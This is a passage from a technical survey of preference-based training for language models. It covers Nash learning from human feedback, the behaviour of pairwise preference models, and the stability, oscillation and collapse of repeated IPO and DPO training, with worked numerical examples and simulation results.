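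The equilibrium also provides a way to measure progress without a fixed anchor. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses the duality gap, which is zero at an equilibrium and positive for any policy that some opponent can beat. But computing the gap requires finding the best opponent, which for a language model takes separate training.

In practice each player also pays a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

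π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y ≻ π | x) / β )

This is the IPO target with the policy itself in place of μ. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls this a quantal response equilibrium and notes that all the game-theoretic algorithms the paper discusses are designed to find it.

The penalty lets poor responses influence the result again. With a uniform π_ref and β = 0.1, the equilibrium in the list example is 54% list, 41% clear paragraph and 5% clumsy paragraph. With β = 1, it is 35%, 37% and 28%. The clear paragraph is now the most likely response because the penalty keeps clumsy paragraphs common and the clear paragraph nearly always beats them.

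Munos and colleagues also argue that an equilibrium represents disagreement better than a reward model does. In their example, each of three groups of annotators has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers response 2 to 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of annotators respectively, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty chooses responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. If the groups' shares change to 40%, 30% and 30%, the probabilities become 30%, 30% and 40%. A policy that maximises a reward model's score would instead switch from always giving response 1 to always giving response 2. A KL penalty would soften that switch, so the two policies' reactions differ most when the penalty is weak.

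The two goals can differ even under Bradley–Terry if something restricts the policy. Suppose exp(r) is 1, 9 and 2 for three responses, and the model must give response 1 twice as often as response 2. Mixing those two responses gives an average score r of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving response 3, but annotators prefer response 3 to the mixture 50.5% of the time.

### Whether a pairwise model depends less on the competitors

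Nash learning requires a preference probability for any two responses the players might write. Munos and colleagues estimate it with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one annotators will prefer. They argue that such a model depends much less on the sampling distribution than a reward model does.

When preferences violate Bradley–Terry, a reward model's scores depend on how often each comparison appears in the data, but a preference model can learn a separate number for each pair. In the list example, it can learn 55%, 55% and 95% however often each of the three responses appears. Munos and colleagues conclude that a trainer who collects data in rounds would have to relearn a reward model each time, but could keep a preference model and add to it.

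This is correct if the data are unlimited and include every pair, and the model can represent every preference. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence can return with limited data or an approximate model. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and clumsy paragraphs make up 0.1% of the samples while lists and clear paragraphs share the rest equally. About 5,000 comparisons are between the list and the clear paragraph, which gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Only about 10 are between the list and the clumsy paragraph, which gives a standard error of 16 points. If a later policy writes more clumsy paragraphs, the game will depend on that imprecise estimate.

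Like a reward model, a real preference model may fail to tell some responses apart or generalise badly to unfamiliar text. A pairwise model therefore removes the distortion of forcing preferences into single scores, but it doesn't solve the coverage problem.

The paper's experiment doesn't settle how much this matters, because the training and test comparisons came from the same dataset. Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data. Test accuracy peaked at about 78% for the preference model and 76% for the reward model. A better test would train both on responses from one group of models and measure how much accuracy each loses on responses from another.

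### Training against oneself

Training may not find an equilibrium even if one exists. In self-play, the policy improves against its current self, and it may circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues do not expect plain self-play to converge, even with exact probabilities.

Their alternative, Nash-MD, uses a weaker opponent. At each step it forms a mixture of the current policy and π_ref by averaging their log-probabilities. It then reweights this mixture to favor responses that are more likely to beat it. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes that every response has its own adjustable probability and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, that the preference model is known.

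For language models, Munos and colleagues approximate this by mixing the two models' scores at each token and taking ordinary gradient steps. They trained summarisation policies for 10,000 steps against different opponents and used the larger PaLM 2 model to evaluate the results.

| Opponent during training | Wins against starting model | Wins against self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
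| Mixture, 12.5% weight on starting model | 98.2% | 59.2% |
| Mixture, 75% weight on starting model | 96.5% | 31.0% |
| Starting model only | 94.3% | 21.1% |

The policy trained only against the starting model did worst, even when the starting model was its opponent. It also did worst on the penalised win rate it was trained to maximise, scoring 0.933 compared with 0.981 for self-play. This fits the earlier point about weak anchors.

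The self-play policy won 48.9% of the time against the ordinary RLHF policy, and the policy with the 12.5% mixture won 59.8%. Munos and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the comparison with RLHF, which used a different kind of preference information. They used the same settings for all the game-based methods and present the results as an illustration.

### Repeating IPO

Chen and colleagues analyse what happens when a trainer runs IPO again and again on data that come partly from the latest model. Each round has four steps:

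1. Set the reference policy to a mixture proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy. With α = 0 the reference never changes, and with α = 1 it is always the latest model.
2. Draw responses from μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀, where π₀ is a fixed outside source and λ is the on-policy share.
3. Find s_t(y), the probability that annotators prefer y to a response from μ_t.
4. Make the next policy proportional to the new reference times exp(s_t(y)/β).

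The analysis assumes that the trainer knows the preferences exactly and reaches the IPO optimum in every round. If all samples are on-policy and the process converges, it converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game with β(1 − α) in place of β. Letting the reference follow the model therefore weakens the penalty in the long run.

The process may never settle. Suppose three responses form a cycle, each beating the next with probability 0.5 + a, and both π_ref and π₀ are uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

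α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

A small deviation from uniform grows each round by a factor equal to the square root of the left side. Deviations also rotate. If response 1 becomes slightly too common, the response that beats it gains in the next round, and then the response that beats that one.

With a = 0.3, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the left side is 3.25 for λ = 1, so small deviations grow by a factor of 1.8 per round. For λ = 0.2, the left side is 0.37, so small deviations shrink by about 40% per round. The following runs start from a policy that gives response 1 half the time.

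| Round | Responses 1, 2, 3 with λ = 1 | Responses 1, 2, 3 with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 1 | 35%, 12%, 53% | 41%, 25%, 34% |
| 2 | 8%, 26%, 66% | 35%, 28%, 37% |
| 3 | 2%, 84%, 13% | 32%, 31%, 37% |
| 4 | 50%, 49%, 1% | 32%, 33%, 35% |
| 5 | 91%, 5%, 3% | 32%, 34%, 34% |

Anyone who tested the first model after round 3 would conclude that training favours response 2, but would conclude the same of response 1 after round 5, even though the annotators' preferences did not change.

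If α = 1 and some samples are on-policy, the uniform policy is unstable for every β. For smaller α, the trainer can restore stability by using more outside samples or a larger β. The trainer can also take smaller steps towards the same equilibrium. For example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 and α from 0.5 to 0.875 keeps β(1 − α) at 0.05 but lowers the left side from 3.25 to 0.95 when all samples are on-policy.

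DPO behaves similarly, but with 16a² in place of a² in the condition. The 16 arises because, near an even split, a small change in a preference probability changes its log-odds by four times as much, and this factor of four is squared in the condition. In the example with λ = 0.2, the left side of the condition becomes 2.17, so DPO is unstable at settings where IPO is stable.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy and for any preferences:

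α + λ‖P − ½‖/(2β) < 1

P − ½ is the table of preference probabilities with one half subtracted from every entry, and ‖·‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the three-way cycle, the norm is √3 a, or about 0.52. With λ = 0.2 the left side is 1.02, so the theorem narrowly fails to guarantee convergence, even though the uniform policy is locally stable. With λ = 0.19 the theorem guarantees convergence.

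The condition can be very conservative when there are many responses. Chen and colleagues prove that the norm is at most (K − 1)/2 for K responses. With 1,000 responses, β = 0.1 and α = 0, a trainer who relied on this bound alone would have to keep the on-policy share below about 0.04% to guarantee convergence.

### Concentration on one response

If preferences have no cycles, the process can collapse onto a single response. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences in which each response does strictly better than the next-ranked response against at least one opponent. If α = 1, the probability of the best response approaches 100%. If α is below 1, the fixed part of the reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy still gets arbitrarily close to it as β(1 − α) shrinks.

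The case of two responses shows why. If annotators prefer the better one with probability p, and π_ref gives both equally often, the log-odds of the better response change as follows:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + (p − 0.5)/β

The log-odds of the better response settle at (p − 0.5)/[β(1 − α)]. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the policy then gives the better response 73% of the time for α = 0, 88% for α = 0.5 and 99.995% for α = 0.9. With α = 1, the log-odds rise by 1 every round without limit. A mild majority preference becomes near-certainty because the reference keeps each round's gain and the next round adds to it.

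The on-policy share λ does not appear in this formula. Outside samples change which opponents the better response faces, but its advantage over the worse response is 10 points against either opponent. With more responses, λ affects the size of each step, but under strong transitivity no source of samples can reverse the step's direction. Adding a fixed outside source therefore doesn't prevent concentration by itself, even if that source is very diverse.

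In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the outcome depends much more on how far the reference follows the model than on where the responses come from. The starting model, which writes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, serves as both π_ref and the outside source. With α = 0.9 and β = 1, the process settles at 51%, 35% and 14% if every sample comes from the outside source, and at 54%, 32% and 14% if every sample is on-policy. With α = 0 and only outside samples, it stays at 12.5%, 32.4% and 55.1%.

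Concentrating on one response can be acceptable, since the best response also has the highest win rate. It is a problem when 40% of users would prefer the other answer, or when the model needs to give varied answers.

### Simulations on HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the process on the 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive preference tables they had built from HelpSteer's ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They had excluded another 2,455 tables that were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive. They applied the IPO formula to each remaining table for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy. The policy was a list of four probabilities, not a language model.

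On the cyclic tables, the average size of the oscillations increased with both α and λ/β. It also varied widely between tables, so settings that produced strong oscillations on one could produce almost none on another. On the strongly transitive tables, higher values of α or λ/β drove the policy's entropy close to zero. When Chen and colleagues replaced the exact probabilities in one table of each kind with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair, they still saw convergence, collapse and cycling.

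The simulations confirm that the formula behaves on less tidy tables as the theorems predict, but they are weaker evidence about human preferences. HelpSteer's annotators rated responses one at a time, and the cycles arose because the researchers chose a rating attribute at random for each pair, so one comparison might reward correctness and the next verbosity. Real annotators may switch criteria in this way, but the data don't show how often they do.

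### Instability in real training

Language-model training usually runs for far fewer than 3,000 rounds. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, for example, Llama 3's gains from its own responses came from two rounds. Those gains are a poor guide to what many more rounds would do, and win rate doesn't measure variety. But concentration might need only a few rounds. In the two-response example with α = 1, the better response reaches 95% after three rounds.

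*S-SPPO* (2026) reports that self-play preference training can degenerate when the judge confidently prefers one of two responses that mean nearly the same thing. The true preference between two paraphrases should be close to 50%. If the judge puts it at 90%, a policy that wrote both equally often would write the favoured one 98% of the time after one round of IPO with β = 0.1. The model loses variety without gaining quality, and the cause is a labelling error rather than a preference cycle or a real majority preference.

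The method in *S-SPPO* adjusts the judge's preferences according to how similar the responses are in meaning, and keeps the model's internal representations of them distinct. It reached a length-corrected win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 without human-labelled data. The paper argues that the method also preserves diversity, which the win rate doesn't measure.

Some self-play methods use no judge. *SPACE* (2025) describes a version of IPO in which a high-quality example from a fixed dataset always wins and a response from the previous round's model always loses. The previous model is also the reference, so α = 1. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' process, the winners never come from the model. If the model came to match the examples, winners and losers would have the same distribution, and the pushes on them would cancel on average.

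Collapse also occurs in self-play training for reasoning. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes it partly to a "diversity illusion" and counters it with a memory-based penalty and a skill-based measure of diversity. The paper concerns reasoning tasks rather than annotators' comparisons, so it is stronger evidence for the general worry about models learning from their own data than for the mechanisms in the IPO analysis.
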